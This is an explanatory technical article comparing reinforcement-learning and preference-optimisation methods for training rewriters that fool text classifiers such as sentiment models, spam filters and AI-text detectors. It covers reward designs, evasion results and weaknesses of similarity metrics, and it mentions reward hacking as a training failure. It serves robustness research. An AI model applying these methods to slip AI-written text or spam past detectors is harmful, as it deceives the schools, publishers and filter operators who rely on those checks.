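# Training text rewriters to fool a classifier: PPO and DPO compared

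## What does it mean to train a rewriter against a text classifier?

A text classifier is a model that assigns a piece of text one label from a fixed set. Examples include spam filters, models that sort film reviews into positive and negative, and models that estimate whether a person or a language model wrote an essay. Most classifiers compute a probability for each label, usually called the score or confidence, and output the label with the highest probability.

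An adversarial example is a text deliberately altered so that a classifier mislabels it after labeling the original correctly. The change can be as small as one letter. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) includes the review sentence "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd", which a sentiment classifier based on the language model BERT correctly labels negative. Changing "film" to "films" flips the label to positive, though no reader would take the new sentence for praise.

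Any edit to a text is visible, whereas two images can look identical even if every pixel differs, so a definition of an adversarial text has to say which edits count. Morris and colleagues require the altered text to fool the model and satisfy constraints on meaning, grammar, overlap with the original wording, and whether a reader would suspect tampering. Which constraints apply depends on the use. For example, a limit on the number of changed characters makes sense for misspellings but very little sense for paraphrases.

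Label invariance is the requirement that a human would give the altered text the same label as the original. Without it, the classifier may be right to change its answer. Keeping the meaning usually keeps the label, but not always. If the task is to tell Modern from Early Modern English, replacing "why" with "wherefore" preserves the meaning but changes the correct label. A rewrite can also change the meaning and keep the label, as when a film review loses a plot detail but stays just as negative.

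A rewriter here is a language model trained to rewrite a source text so that a classifier mislabels the new version. The classifier it learns to fool is called the target classifier, or victim model. Researchers often keep a second, held-out classifier out of training to test whether the rewrites also fool classifiers other than the target. They can use the target's score as the reward for a reinforcement-learning method such as PPO (proximal policy optimisation), or to rank pairs of rewrites for DPO (direct preference optimisation), which trains the rewriter directly on better and worse outputs.

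### Searching for each text, or training once

The older approach involves no training. Its standard example is TextFooler, from *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019). TextFooler deletes each word in turn and ranks the words by how far each deletion lowers the classifier's score for the correct label. Starting with the most influential word, it collects up to 50 near-synonyms and drops those that are a different part of speech or that change the sentence's overall meaning too much by an automatic measure. It then tries the remaining candidates on the classifier. If one flips the label, the search ends. Otherwise, the algorithm keeps the candidate that lowers the score most and moves to the next word.

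Each trial is a query to the classifier. Against BERT, TextFooler needed an average of 166 queries for reviews of about 20 words and 1,134 for reviews of about 215. Newer searches use different strategies but still query the classifier many times for each text. *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (Singh, Brownlee and Elawady, 2026) uses a genetic algorithm, which maintains a population of candidate edits, recombines the more successful ones and adds random replacements. The algorithm took roughly 90 to 220 queries per text. On short film reviews, it cut BERT's accuracy from 84% to under 20% while changing about a fifth of the words. Nothing learned on one text carries over to the next, so the number of queries per text doesn't fall as more texts are attacked.

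A trained rewriter does most of that work in advance. Roth, Jauregi Unanue and colleagues (2024), in *A Constraint-Enforcing Reward for Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers*, fine-tuned a paraphrase model against a sentiment classifier, then generated 48 rewrites of each new sentence, using one query to test each rewrite. On film reviews, at least one rewrite succeeded for 85.5% of sentences. A version of TextFooler held to the same constraints succeeded for 67.7% with 52 queries. The most thorough search reached 93.9% but needed 976 queries on average, and the corresponding search on financial news needed 1,331.

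Those counts leave out the queries made during training, which can be numerous. *StealthRL* (Ranganath and Ramesh, 2026) trained a four-billion-parameter rewriter against two detectors of AI-written text. Training made three passes over 10,000 texts, with eight rewrites of each text per pass, for a total of about 240,000 rewrites, all scored by both detectors. Once trained, the model produces one rewrite per text and makes no queries. As a rough comparison across different tasks, a search that makes 1,000 queries per text would exceed the training total after a few hundred texts, and one that makes 100 would exceed it after a few thousand. The number of training queries matters little to anyone who runs the classifier on their own machines.

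The two approaches can be combined. *RL-ATTACK* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses reinforcement learning to train a small BERT-based model to propose replacement words, then uses a search to try them out. On natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, this took 13 to 16 queries per text, compared with 60 to 86 for TextFooler. Training accounts for only part of that saving. The same search using BERT without this training took 14 to 32 queries and cut the target's accuracy to between 2% and 6%, compared with 1% to 2% with training.

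### What the trainer can see

An attacker can have one of three levels of access to the target classifier. With full, or white-box, access, the attacker has the classifier's weights and can compute gradients, which measure how the score would change with a small change in any internal quantity. HotFlip, described in *Evasion Attacks* (2026), uses gradients to pick character and word edits. *A Grey-box Text Attack Framework using Explainable AI* (2025) discusses an earlier generator that was trained jointly with its target and needed the target's architecture and weights. The paper criticizes this requirement because outsiders rarely have that information.

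With score access, also called soft-label access, the attacker sends in a text and gets back the classifier's probabilities. With label-only, or hard-label, access, the attacker gets back only the winning label. Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *LBA*, regard label-only access as the realistic case because most commercial interfaces withhold confidence scores. Roth and colleagues defend score access because most models on the Hugging Face hub, a public repository, report those scores. Both seem right about the systems they have in mind. Papers use "black box" for both kinds of access, so the term alone doesn't identify which is meant.

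A trainer with access to the classifier's scores can reward partial progress, such as a rewrite that lowers the confidence in the correct label from 0.99 to 0.60. With labels alone, that rewrite looks the same as one that achieved nothing. Guo and colleagues work around this limit in a search attack by counting which word positions have flipped the label before. They also try to use few queries, because queries cost money and a stream of near-identical inputs can expose the sender.

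Even with full access to a differentiable classifier, ordinary gradient descent can't run through the classifier and into the rewriter, because the rewriter outputs words. The method works for image generators because a small change to a pixel changes the score slightly. A rewriter's parameters set the probability of each next token (a word or piece of a word), and sampling then picks one. A small change in the parameters either leaves the picked token the same or replaces it with a different one, so the score of the finished text provides no gradient for updating the rewriter.

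Reinforcement learning avoids the problem by treating the rewriter as a policy, a probability distribution over possible rewrites of a given source. Each sampled rewrite receives a reward, a number computed from the classifier's score and usually from some measure of similarity to the source. Text is discrete, but the average reward over all the texts the policy might produce changes smoothly as their probabilities change. Policy-gradient methods raise that average by making well-rewarded samples more probable. They need only the classifier's scores, not its gradients.

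### Early attempts, 2017 and 2019

The idea is older than today's language models. *DANCin SEQ2SEQ* (Wong, 2017) trained a recurrent network to rewrite spam from the Enron email collection so that a simple word-counting filter would pass it. The reward was a weighted sum of the filter's non-spam probability and the similarity between source and rewrite. The network learned to replace or delete words typical of spam, but most of the rewrites that Wong prints scored below the 0.5 non-spam probability needed to pass. In one, the probability rose from 0.00008 to 0.002. Every run collapsed into repetitive, nearly meaningless output within one to four passes over the data.

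*Generating Black-Box Adversarial Examples for Text Classifiers Using a Deep Reinforced Model* (Vijayaraghavan and Roy, 2019) gave its network a stronger start by first training it on five million paraphrase pairs with added misspellings. It then applied a reward for lowering the target classifier's confidence, preserving the meaning and staying close to the original spelling. The rewrites cut a film-review classifier's accuracy from 89.95% to 18.5%. Without the reinforcement stage, the network cut it only to about 56%, so the reward accounted for much of the drop. Human judges labelled 100 successful rewrites, and 94.6% of their labels matched the original. They rated similarity to the source at only 1.9 on a scale from 0 to 3, which suggests that the rewrites preserved the label better than the meaning.

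### The shared objective

Current rewriters start from a language model that can already paraphrase, and most training schemes try to keep it from forgetting how. They hold on to a frozen copy from before the training, the reference model, and charge the policy for moving away from it. The charge is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another. Training then maximises

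$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\big]$$

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

Here $x$ is a source text, $y$ a rewrite, $r$ the reward, $\pi_\theta$ the policy with parameters $\theta$, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the reference model. The objective is the expected reward minus $\beta$ times the divergence.

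Suppose the policy gives a rewrite a probability of 0.1 and the reference model gives it 0.001. The log ratio is about 4.6, so a beta of 0.05 subtracts 0.23 from the rewrite's reward and a beta of 0.5 subtracts 2.3. If the reward is the drop in the classifier's confidence, that drop cannot exceed 1, so the larger penalty is more than the rewrite could gain by fooling the classifier. With a beta of zero there is no penalty, and training can push the policy towards any string that scores well, including gibberish. This is a form of reward hacking, which means earning reward in a way the designer did not want.

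The penalty protects fluency more directly than meaning. Incoherent text gets a large penalty because it has a very low probability under a paraphrase model, but a fluent sentence that drops a "not" may get only a small one. This is why most designs also add a similarity term or a hard constraint to the reward.

Implementations of the KL penalty differ. Roth and colleagues divide the log-probabilities by the length of the rewrite so that longer outputs are not penalised more, and Ranganath and Ramesh set the penalty coefficient to 0.05. Chen and colleagues use no KL penalty, but limit drift by training only about 0.6 million of their model's 109.5 million parameters and letting it change only a few tokens per text. DPO starts from the same KL-regularised objective but optimises it without a reinforcement-learning loop.

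### How studies measure success

Attack success rate is the share of source texts for which the attack fools the classifier, but papers count successes under very different conditions. Roth and colleagues count a success if any of 48 rewrites flips the label and passes their automatic constraints. Ranganath and Ramesh allow one rewrite, don't test whether it keeps the meaning, and count every AI-written text that passes a detector at a strict threshold. They report a success rate of 97.6%, against a baseline of 55.0% for the untouched AI texts. Some papers instead report the classifier's accuracy after the attack, where lower is better for the attacker.

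The share of AI texts a detector catches depends on its threshold. The true positive rate at a 1% false positive rate is the share it catches when the threshold is set so that it wrongly flags 1% of human texts. Schools and publishers care about this number because a false positive means accusing an innocent writer. AUROC, which needs no threshold, is the probability that the detector scores a random AI text above a random human one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

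AUROC and the detection rate at a strict threshold can differ sharply. After the rewriting in *StealthRL*, one detector kept an AUROC of 0.69 but caught only 0.2% of AI texts at the strict threshold. Another, Binoculars, fell to an AUROC of 0.055, far below chance, because it nearly always ranked a rewrite as more human than a human text. Reversing its scores would separate the rewrites from the human texts well, but only someone who knew the ranking was inverted would know to do that.

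Four further measures look at the rewrite itself:

- **Embedding similarity** turns each text into a vector and takes the cosine of the angle between the two, with 1 for identical direction.
- **BERTScore** matches the individual tokens of the two texts by their meaning in context and summarises how well they align.
- **Entailment** uses a language-inference model to estimate whether each text follows from the other. Ranganath and Ramesh take the lower of the two probabilities, so a rewrite that adds or loses a claim should score badly.
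- **Perplexity** is a language model's average surprise at each token, where lower usually means more fluent.

The following figures from Ranganath and Ramesh compare all of these. The plain paraphrases come from the same base model without the adversarial training.

| Measure | Original AI text | Plain paraphrase | Trained rewriter |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positive rate at 1% false positives, mean of four detectors | 0.450 | 0.284 | 0.024 |
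| AUROC, mean of four detectors | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.43 |
| Embedding similarity | 1.000 | 0.974 | 0.901 |
| BERTScore | 1.000 | 0.926 | 0.868 |
| Entailment, weaker direction | 0.991 | 0.967 | 0.316 |
| Perplexity | 26.7 | 24.6 | 148.7 |

The results in the entailment row are less reassuring than the embedding similarity of 0.901. Embedding similarity can be high when two texts share a topic and much of their content, even if a claim has changed. A study that reports only embedding similarity therefore provides little evidence that the rewrites preserve meaning.

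Human ratings depend on how the question is worded. Jin and colleagues asked judges whether TextFooler's sentences were similar to the originals and got an average of 0.91 out of 1 on film reviews. Morris and colleagues argue that people call two sentences similar when they differ by only a word or two, even if the meaning changes. They asked instead whether the changes preserved the meaning, and TextFooler averaged 3.28 out of 5, below their threshold of 4. When they tightened the attack's constraints to match human judgement, its success rate fell from over 80% to under 20%. Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, went further and concluded that 96% to 99% of the word-substitution attacks they analysed did not preserve meaning. These results concern word swaps. A trained rewriter has more freedom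 both to find natural phrasing and to change what the text claims.

### Who trains rewriters, and the misuse risk

Most published work comes from university groups and is usually meant to test robustness. A classifier that scores well on ordinary text may fail badly on text written to fool it, and a trained rewriter finds many such failures. These examples can then be used, with their original labels, to retrain the classifier. In a small early trial, Jin and colleagues retrained BERT with TextFooler's examples added. Its accuracy on film reviews under a fresh attack rose from 11.5% to 18.7%, which was an improvement but still weak.

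Another motive is privacy. A classifier can identify an author by writing style, so the author may want a rewriter that disguises it. *RL-Finetuned LLMs for Privacy-Preserving Synthetic Rewriting* (2025) trains a rewriter with GRPO, a relative of PPO, to balance privacy against keeping the meaning and keeping the text useful for tasks such as sentiment analysis.

Spammers can use the same training, as can students who pass off generated essays as their own. Ranganath and Ramesh call the technique dual-use, present their work as a stress test for detector developers, and have published both the code and the trained model. Search attacks are easier to notice because they send the target many near-copies of one text, which its operator can limit or flag, whereas a rewriter trained offline against other detectors sends only the finished text.

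## How does the reward balance fooling the classifier against keeping the meaning?

Whoever trains a rewriter must choose a formula for the reward $r(x,y)$ in the objective it maximises. If the reward counts only the classifier's score, the rewriter can earn more by changing what the text says, since turning a hostile film review into a friendly one reliably lowers a classifier's confidence in "negative". The rewriter learns to copy the source if only similarity is rewarded. Four published designs balance these two aims differently, as a small invented example shows.

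Suppose a classifier with two labels gives a source text a probability of 0.90 on its true label, and the rewriter produces three versions.

| Rewrite | Probability of true label | Drop from 0.90 | Similarity to source |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.95 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.40 |

Most people would want rewrite B. Rewrite A stays close to the source, but the classifier still labels it correctly because 0.60 is more than half. Rewrite C fools the classifier thoroughly but loses most of the content.

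### A weighted sum

The simplest design adds the two goals together:

$$r(x,y)=w_E\,E(x,y)+w_S\,S(x,y)$$

Here $E$ measures evasion, $S$ measures similarity, and the weights stay fixed throughout training. If $E$ is the drop in the classifier's confidence and both weights are 1, B's reward is 1.45, and A and C each get 1.25. If the similarity weight is cut to 0.1, C has the highest reward at 0.89, followed by B at 0.685 and A at 0.395. B has the highest reward for any similarity weight between about 0.56 and 3. This range is wide but depends on these three rewrites, and a trainer has to set the weight before seeing any rewrites.

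Ranganath and Ramesh use this design in *StealthRL*, with a weight of 1.0 on evasion and 0.1 on similarity. Evasion is one minus a weighted average of two detectors' AI probabilities, and similarity is measured with embeddings from a model called E5. They kept the similarity weight small because, they argue, a rewrite that detectors still catch has failed at its main task, and the KL penalty also helps protect the meaning.

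The real imbalance is far larger than ten to one. Before weighting, the training code rescales the evasion term by its running mean and standard deviation and clips it to between −3 and 3, but leaves the similarity term unchanged. Improving evasion by one standard deviation therefore adds 1.0 to the reward, while a drop in similarity from 0.97 to 0.90 subtracts 0.007.

That may be why the weight had so little effect in the early trials. Average similarity should have risen with the weight, but it fell slightly, from 0.978 with no similarity term to 0.970 at a weight of 0.1, 0.968 at 0.3, and 0.964 when the reward contained only similarity. The term looks more useful in a later comparison on 1,000 AI texts, where similarity was 0.909 without it and 0.973 with it, and a language model's rating of the writing went from 1.63 to 4.10 out of 5. On the full test set, however, the final rewriter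 scored 0.901 for similarity and 2.51 for writing quality, which is closer to the run without the term. These results don't make clear how much the term contributed.

Weights can also fail more generally when one goal is much easier than another. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) studied language models trained on several rewards at once, in tasks such as solving maths problems within a length limit. They found that the models tend to pursue the easier goal almost regardless of the weights. Raising the weight on the harder goal helps only if the increase is large enough to offset the difference in difficulty, and sometimes not even then.

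### A gate

Roth and colleagues avoid the trade by paying nothing for a rewrite that breaks any of their constraints. Their reward is

$$r(x,y)=\max\big(0,\ \min(10,\ 35\,\delta(x,y)\,V(x,y))\big)$$

where $V$ is the drop in the classifier's confidence in the true label, and $\delta$ is 1 if the rewrite passes every test and 0 otherwise. The tests are:

- A language-inference model must put the probability that the rewrite contradicts the source below 0.2.
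- Embedding similarity must be at least 0.8.
- A model trained to judge grammatical acceptability must give the rewrite a probability of at least 0.5.
- The lengths must be within 30 characters of each other.
- The rewrite must not begin or end with a contrast phrase such as "however" or "nonetheless", unless the source does.

Roth and colleagues added the last two after watching what the rewriter did without them.

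If the gate uses only the similarity threshold and the reward is the plain drop in confidence, A gets 0.30, B gets 0.60 and C gets 0. B gets the highest reward, and no weight is needed. C would still get 0 if it drove the classifier's confidence to zero.

With the constants 35 and 10, the reward reaches its cap once confidence has fallen by 10/35, or about 0.29, so A and B both earn 10. A rewrite that the classifier still labels correctly can therefore earn as much as one that fools it. In a two-label task, this can happen whenever the classifier's starting confidence is above about 0.79. The cap also has an advantage, because a rewriter that has reached it gains nothing by damaging the text further to lower the confidence from 0.30 to 0.05. Roth and colleagues use the attack success rate on separate validation texts, which counts flipped labels, to decide when to stop training.

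The size of the reward also affects how much the KL penalty matters. Their beta of 0.4 is less strict than it looks because it multiplies a log-probability ratio averaged over the tokens of the rewrite. If the policy makes each token about 2.7 times as likely as the reference model does, the penalty is 0.4, while the reward can be as high as 10. Beta values are hard to compare across studies unless the rewards are on the same scale.

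A gate gives the rewriter less to learn from. A rewrite with a similarity of 0.79 gets the same zero reward as one with 0.05, even though it nearly passed. If every rewrite of a source fails, the rewriter can't learn from the reward which changes would help. This is less likely if the rewriter starts as a model that already paraphrases well. Above the threshold, a rewrite with a similarity of 0.95 gets no more reward for it than one with 0.80, so the rewriter can give up any similarity beyond the minimum to better fool the classifier.

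A rewrite can also pass every test and still get a fact wrong. One source sentence in the financial news data reports that net sales fell to EUR 49.8 million from EUR 59.9 million. Roth and colleagues include this among their successful rewrites: "Net sales were limited to EUR 49.8 million from EUR 59." The earlier figure has lost its decimal and its "million". A change of a few characters was evidently too small to fail any of the thresholds.

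*GDPO* offers some support for gates in general. When Liu, Dong and colleagues gave the easier reward only if the harder one had reached a threshold, their models did better on the highest-priority goal than when that goal was simply given more weight. The parallel with rewriting is loose, because the condition in the maths task was the hard part, a correct answer, while the condition in Roth and colleagues' reward is keeping the meaning, which the rewriter can satisfy by copying the source. None of the published tests covered here compares a gate with a weighted sum on the same rewriter and classifier.

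### A length penalty, with meaning left to the KL term

A reward can also leave out similarity altogether. Liu, Agarwal and May (2024), in *Authorship Style Transfer with Policy Optimization*, train a model to rewrite a text in another author's style. This is close to fooling an authorship classifier, because the reward comes from a model that judges who wrote the text. For a source $x$ by author $s$ and a target author $t$, it is

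$$r(x,y)=\mathrm{sim}(y,t)+\big[1-\mathrm{sim}(y,s)\big]-\big(L^{0.5}-1\big)$$

$$L=\exp\!\left(1-\frac{\min(|y|,|x|)}{\max(|y|,|x|)}\right)$$

The first two terms reward a style close to the target author's and far from the source author's. The last term penalizes a change in length. It was added because early models trained on the style terms alone sometimes produced empty or very short outputs. The penalty is 0 for a rewrite of the same length, 0.28 for one that is half as long, and 0.65 for an empty one.

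In the invented example, with the drop in confidence replacing the style terms, this design would choose C if all three rewrites were as long as the source. It would choose a full-length B over C only if C were less than about 55% of the source's length or more than 1.8 times as long. The penalty discourages losing content by shortening the text, but has no effect on a full-length rewrite that makes different claims.

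Liu, Agarwal and May left similarity out of the reward to keep training fast and stable, and they credit the KL penalty with preserving the meaning. PPO training lowered average embedding similarity only slightly, from 0.754 to 0.729 on Reddit posts and from 0.917 to 0.905 on essays by learners of English. People also rated how much of the essays' content survived, on a scale from 0 to 2. The average fell from 1.27 for the model before this training stage to 1.02 for a version trained with CPO, a relative of DPO. That drop was statistically significant, although embedding similarity for the same two models fell by only 0.02. The KL penalty seems to have kept the rewrites on topic without keeping all of the original content.

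### A floor and a moving weight

Wang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Detector-Evasive LLM Paraphrasing via Constrained Policy Optimization*, let the trainer specify how much similarity to keep and have the training find the weight. Their method, DEPO, rewrites AI-generated text so that a detector takes it for human writing. It solves

$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\big[1-P_{\mathrm{AI}}(y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb{E}\big[S(x,y)\big]\ge\tau$$

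where $P_{\mathrm{AI}}$ is the detector's probability that the text is AI-generated, $S$ is BERTScore and $\tau$ is a floor, set at 0.85 in the main experiments. A standard way to handle such a constraint is to add it to the objective with a multiplier $\lambda$, which acts as a price on falling short:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta,\lambda)=J_{\mathrm{det}}(\theta)+\lambda\big(J_{\mathrm{sem}}(\theta)-\tau\big)$$

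$J_{\mathrm{det}}$ stands for the quantity to maximise above and $J_{\mathrm{sem}}$ for the average similarity. After each update to the rewriter, DEPO changes the multiplier according to the average similarity $\bar S_t$ of the latest rewrites:

$$\lambda_{t+1}=\max\big(0,\ \lambda_t-0.1\,(\bar S_t-\tau)\big)$$

The multiplier starts at zero, so training at first optimizes only for evasion. If average similarity falls below the floor, the multiplier rises and similarity counts for more in the next update. When the average is back above the floor, the multiplier falls.

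DEPO samples eight rewrites of each source and scores them relative to one another, as GRPO does. It rescales the evasion scores and the similarity scores separately, each to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, then adds them with $\lambda$ as the weight on similarity. *GDPO* explains why the order matters. When two outputs are scored on two rewards that can each be 0 or 1, and one output earns neither, adding before rescaling gives the other output the same score whether it earns one reward or both. Rescaling each reward first gives those two cases different scores. It also prevents the problem in *StealthRL*, where the evasion term varied so much more than the similarity term that similarity hardly counted.

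In the invented example, the rescaled scores are as follows.

| Rewrite | Evasion | Similarity | Total at λ = 0 | Total at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1.26 | 0.91 | −1.26 | −0.35 |
| B | 0.07 | 0.49 | 0.07 | 0.56 |
| C | 1.19 | −1.39 | 1.19 | −0.21 |

At the start, C has the highest reward. The average similarity of the three texts is 0.733, below the floor of 0.85, so the multiplier rises by about 0.012 per update. B's reward overtakes C's when the multiplier reaches 0.59, which would take around 50 updates if the average stayed at 0.733. If the rewriter then produced mostly texts like B, the average would be 0.85 and the multiplier would stop changing.

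Once the multiplier stops changing, it is a fixed weight. In principle, a trainer who knew that weight in advance could get a similar result from a weighted sum of the same rescaled scores. DEPO's advantage is that a similarity floor is easier to choose than a weight, and the same floor can still make sense when the detector or the data changes.

### DEPO against fixed weights

Wang and colleagues compared these options on the MAGE detector, a classifier trained to separate human from AI text across many domains. They trained each version from the same four-billion-parameter model and had it rewrite each of 1,600 AI-written texts once. In the table, a rewrite succeeds if the detector puts the probability of AI authorship below 0.5. The strict column uses the threshold at which the detector wrongly flags 1% of human texts.

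| Training | Success | Success, strict threshold | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rewriting | 0.007 | 0.078 | – |
| Plain paraphrase, no training | 0.030 | 0.276 | 0.854 |
| Evasion only | 0.895 | 0.995 | 0.798 |
| Fixed weight of 0.1 on BERTScore | 0.913 | 0.994 | 0.805 |
| Fixed weight of 0.3 | 0.768 | 0.953 | 0.834 |
| Fixed weight of 0.5 | 0.347 | 0.668 | 0.837 |
| BERTScore only | 0.008 | 0.081 | 0.993 |
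| DEPO, floor of 0.85 | 0.725 | 0.957 | 0.857 |

DEPO is the only trained rewriter in the table that fools the detector often and also meets the floor. Its clearest advantage is over the fixed weight of 0.5, which had a lower success rate and a lower BERTScore. Raising the fixed weight from 0.3 to 0.5 cut success by more than half and raised BERTScore by only 0.003, so the weight was a poor control here too. Compared with the weight of 0.3, DEPO's success rate was about four points lower and its BERTScore was 0.023 higher, and the two were level on evasion at the strict threshold.

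The comparison leaves some doubt. Training with a weight of 0.1 scored higher on evasion than evasion-only training, 0.913 to 0.895, even though its reward was only partly for evasion. Gaps of two points are therefore probably noise between runs. The table has no results for weights between 0.5 and 1, where a weighted sum must cross the floor at some point, but success falls so steeply by 0.5 that a good result there is unlikely. Part of DEPO's lead may also come from the separate rescaling. Wang and colleagues describe the fixed-weight runs as mixtures of the two rewards, and they do not separate the effect of a moving multiplier from the effect of rescaling.

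The evasion reward (one minus the detector's AI probability) depends heavily on the level of the floor. In a smaller test on 640 texts, the reward averaged 0.867 with a floor of 0.80 and 0.707 with a floor of 0.85. With a floor of 0.90 it averaged 0.019, below the 0.040 that plain paraphrasing earned in the main test. Plain paraphrases average 0.854 on BERTScore, so a floor of 0.90 requires the rewriter to stay closer to the source's wording than an ordinary paraphrase does.

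The similarity floor applies to the average, not to each text. If five rewrites in six were like A, with a similarity of 0.95, and the sixth were like C, with 0.40, the average would be 0.858 and the constraint would hold. A rewriter can therefore meet the constraint while ruining some texts, if it copies others almost word for word. Roth and colleagues apply the gate in their reward to each rewrite separately, and at test time they count only rewrites that pass. Someone using DEPO could add the same kind of filter afterwards, but this would lower the success rate somewhat.

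The average BERTScore can also fall below the 0.85 floor on unfamiliar text, because training enforces the floor only on the training data. On academic peer reviews, DEPO's rewrites averaged 0.825. Plain paraphrases of the same reviews averaged 0.818, so the shortfall may be due more to how BERTScore behaves on long technical text than to DEPO. Wang and colleagues suggest scoring ordinary paraphrases and setting the floor near the low end of those scores. For peer reviews, that would put the floor well under 0.85.

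### What the similarity measures miss

All of these designs except the length penalty depend on an automatic measure of meaning, and a rewriter trained on such a measure will tend to preserve only the parts of the meaning that the measure captures.

Embedding similarity barely reflects who did what to whom. Wang and colleagues tested this with the sentence "Alicia gave Marcus the camera before the concert." Swapping the two names reverses the event, yet the similarity score from Sentence-T5, a common embedding model, fell only from 1 to 0.997. Another of their sentences describes a vaccine that works in adults but not in children. Swapping "adults" and "children" reverses which group the vaccine works in, yet the score was still 0.994.

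BERTScore, which compares texts token by token, reacts more strongly to such swaps. The camera sentence scored 0.917 and the vaccine sentence 0.934. Over 143 pairs in which Wang and colleagues altered a role, a condition or a logical relation, BERTScore fell by 8.9% on average and Sentence-T5 similarity by 3.9%. For the 15 pairs with swapped roles, they fell by 6.1% and 0.5%. Wang and colleagues warn that the two scales differ, so the percentages show how each measure responds but can't be compared directly.

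The same figures show that a BERTScore floor can accept a reversed meaning. Plain paraphrases average 0.854, while the reversed camera sentence scores 0.917, so it would pass a floor of 0.85 or even 0.90. BERTScore drops more for honest rewording than for a swap that reverses the meaning. The swaps are single sentences, while the paraphrases are passages of 100 to 500 tokens, so one reversed sentence in a passage that long would lower the score even less.

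A language model's ratings point the same way. Wang and colleagues asked the model to rate, from 1 to 5, how nearly equivalent each of 300 rewrites was to its source. Evasion-only training scored 4.89, DEPO 4.94 and plain paraphrasing 4.96. Scores this high may mean that the model missed errors, but taken at face value they suggest that evasion-only training kept the meaning nearly as well as DEPO, and that much of what the floor preserved was wording. The printed example is consistent with this. The source is a news item about a rower who finished 20th at the Olympics, and the evasion-only version keeps most of its facts but ends with misplaced commas and broken grammar.

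BERTScore values also can't be compared directly across studies. Ranganath and Ramesh reported 0.868 for their rewriter, while Wang and colleagues measured 0.613 for the same rewriter, both on texts from the MAGE benchmark. The score depends on the language model that computes it and on how the rewriter is run, so a minimum of 0.85 is meaningful only within one set-up.

Entailment models come closer to checking what a reader would check, but what they catch depends on how the trainer uses them. Roth and colleagues test only for contradiction, which misses a rewrite that leaves out half the source. Checking only that the rewrite follows from the source misses omissions too. When Wang and colleagues ran the *StealthRL* rewriter on the story about the rower, it returned little more than the first sentence. That sentence follows from the source but doesn't entail the rest of the story, so only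 a check in both directions would catch the omission.

Even a two-way entailment check barely measures tone, emphasis or fluency, and in sentiment analysis tone can decide the correct label. None of the four designs uses two-way entailment as a reward. Ranganath and Ramesh computed it only after training, and found changes of meaning that embedding similarity had missed. Adding it to the reward would discourage such changes, but the rewriter could then learn to fool the entailment model as well as the classifier.

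## How do policy-gradient methods such as PPO train the rewriter?

A reward formula gives each rewrite a number. Policy-gradient methods turn those numbers into changes to the rewriter's weights by repeating four steps:

1. The rewriter samples one or more rewrites of each source text in a small batch.
2. The classifier and any similarity models score the rewrites, and the formula combines the scores into rewards.
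3. The training program compares each reward with the reward it expected for that source. The difference is the advantage, which is positive for a rewrite that did better than expected and negative for one that did worse.
4. The program adjusts the weights so that rewrites with positive advantages become more probable and those with negative advantages less probable.

The next round samples from the updated rewriter, so the training data change as the rewriter does. Rewrites sampled from the current policy are called on-policy data. REINFORCE, PPO and GRPO differ mainly in how they estimate the expected reward in step 3 and how far they let the weights move in step 4.

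### REINFORCE and the baseline

For one source $x$, the average reward is the sum over all possible rewrites of each one's probability times its reward. Only the probabilities depend on the rewriter's parameters $\theta$. Since $\nabla\pi=\pi\,\nabla\log\pi$, the gradient of the average reward is

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[r(x,y)]=\sum_y r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\,\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

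$$\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\sum_{t}\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

where $y_t$ is the rewrite's token number $t$ and $y_{<t}$ the tokens before it. The right-hand side of the first line is an average over rewrites, so a sample can estimate it. REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method, samples a rewrite, computes the gradient of its log-probability and multiplies that by the reward.

REINFORCE's gradient estimate is correct on average but very noisy. Suppose the rewriter can produce only two rewrites, A with a reward of 0.8 and B with a reward of 0.6, and currently picks each half the time. A single parameter controls the choice, and raising it makes A more likely. The gradient of the log-probability is then 0.5 for A and −0.5 for B. If the rewriter samples A, the estimate is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40. If it samples B, the estimate is 0.6 × (−0.5) = −0.30. The average of the two is 0.05, which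 is the correct small push towards A, but the individual estimates are eight and six times as large, and half of them push towards B, the worse rewrite.

Subtracting a baseline $b$ from the reward fixes this. With a baseline of 0.7, the average reward, sampling A gives 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 and sampling B gives (−0.1) × (−0.5) = 0.05. Every sample now gives the right answer. The average hasn't changed, because the probabilities of all rewrites always add up to 1 and so the subtracted part averages to zero:

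$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[b\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]=b\,\nabla_\theta\sum_y\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=b\,\nabla_\theta 1=0$$

This holds as long as the baseline doesn't depend on which rewrite was sampled. With more than two possible rewrites, a baseline reduces the noise but can't remove it. It helps most when it is specific to each source text, since a reward of 0.6 may be excellent for a text the classifier labels with high confidence and poor for one it already nearly mislabels.

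### REINFORCE on a T5 paraphraser

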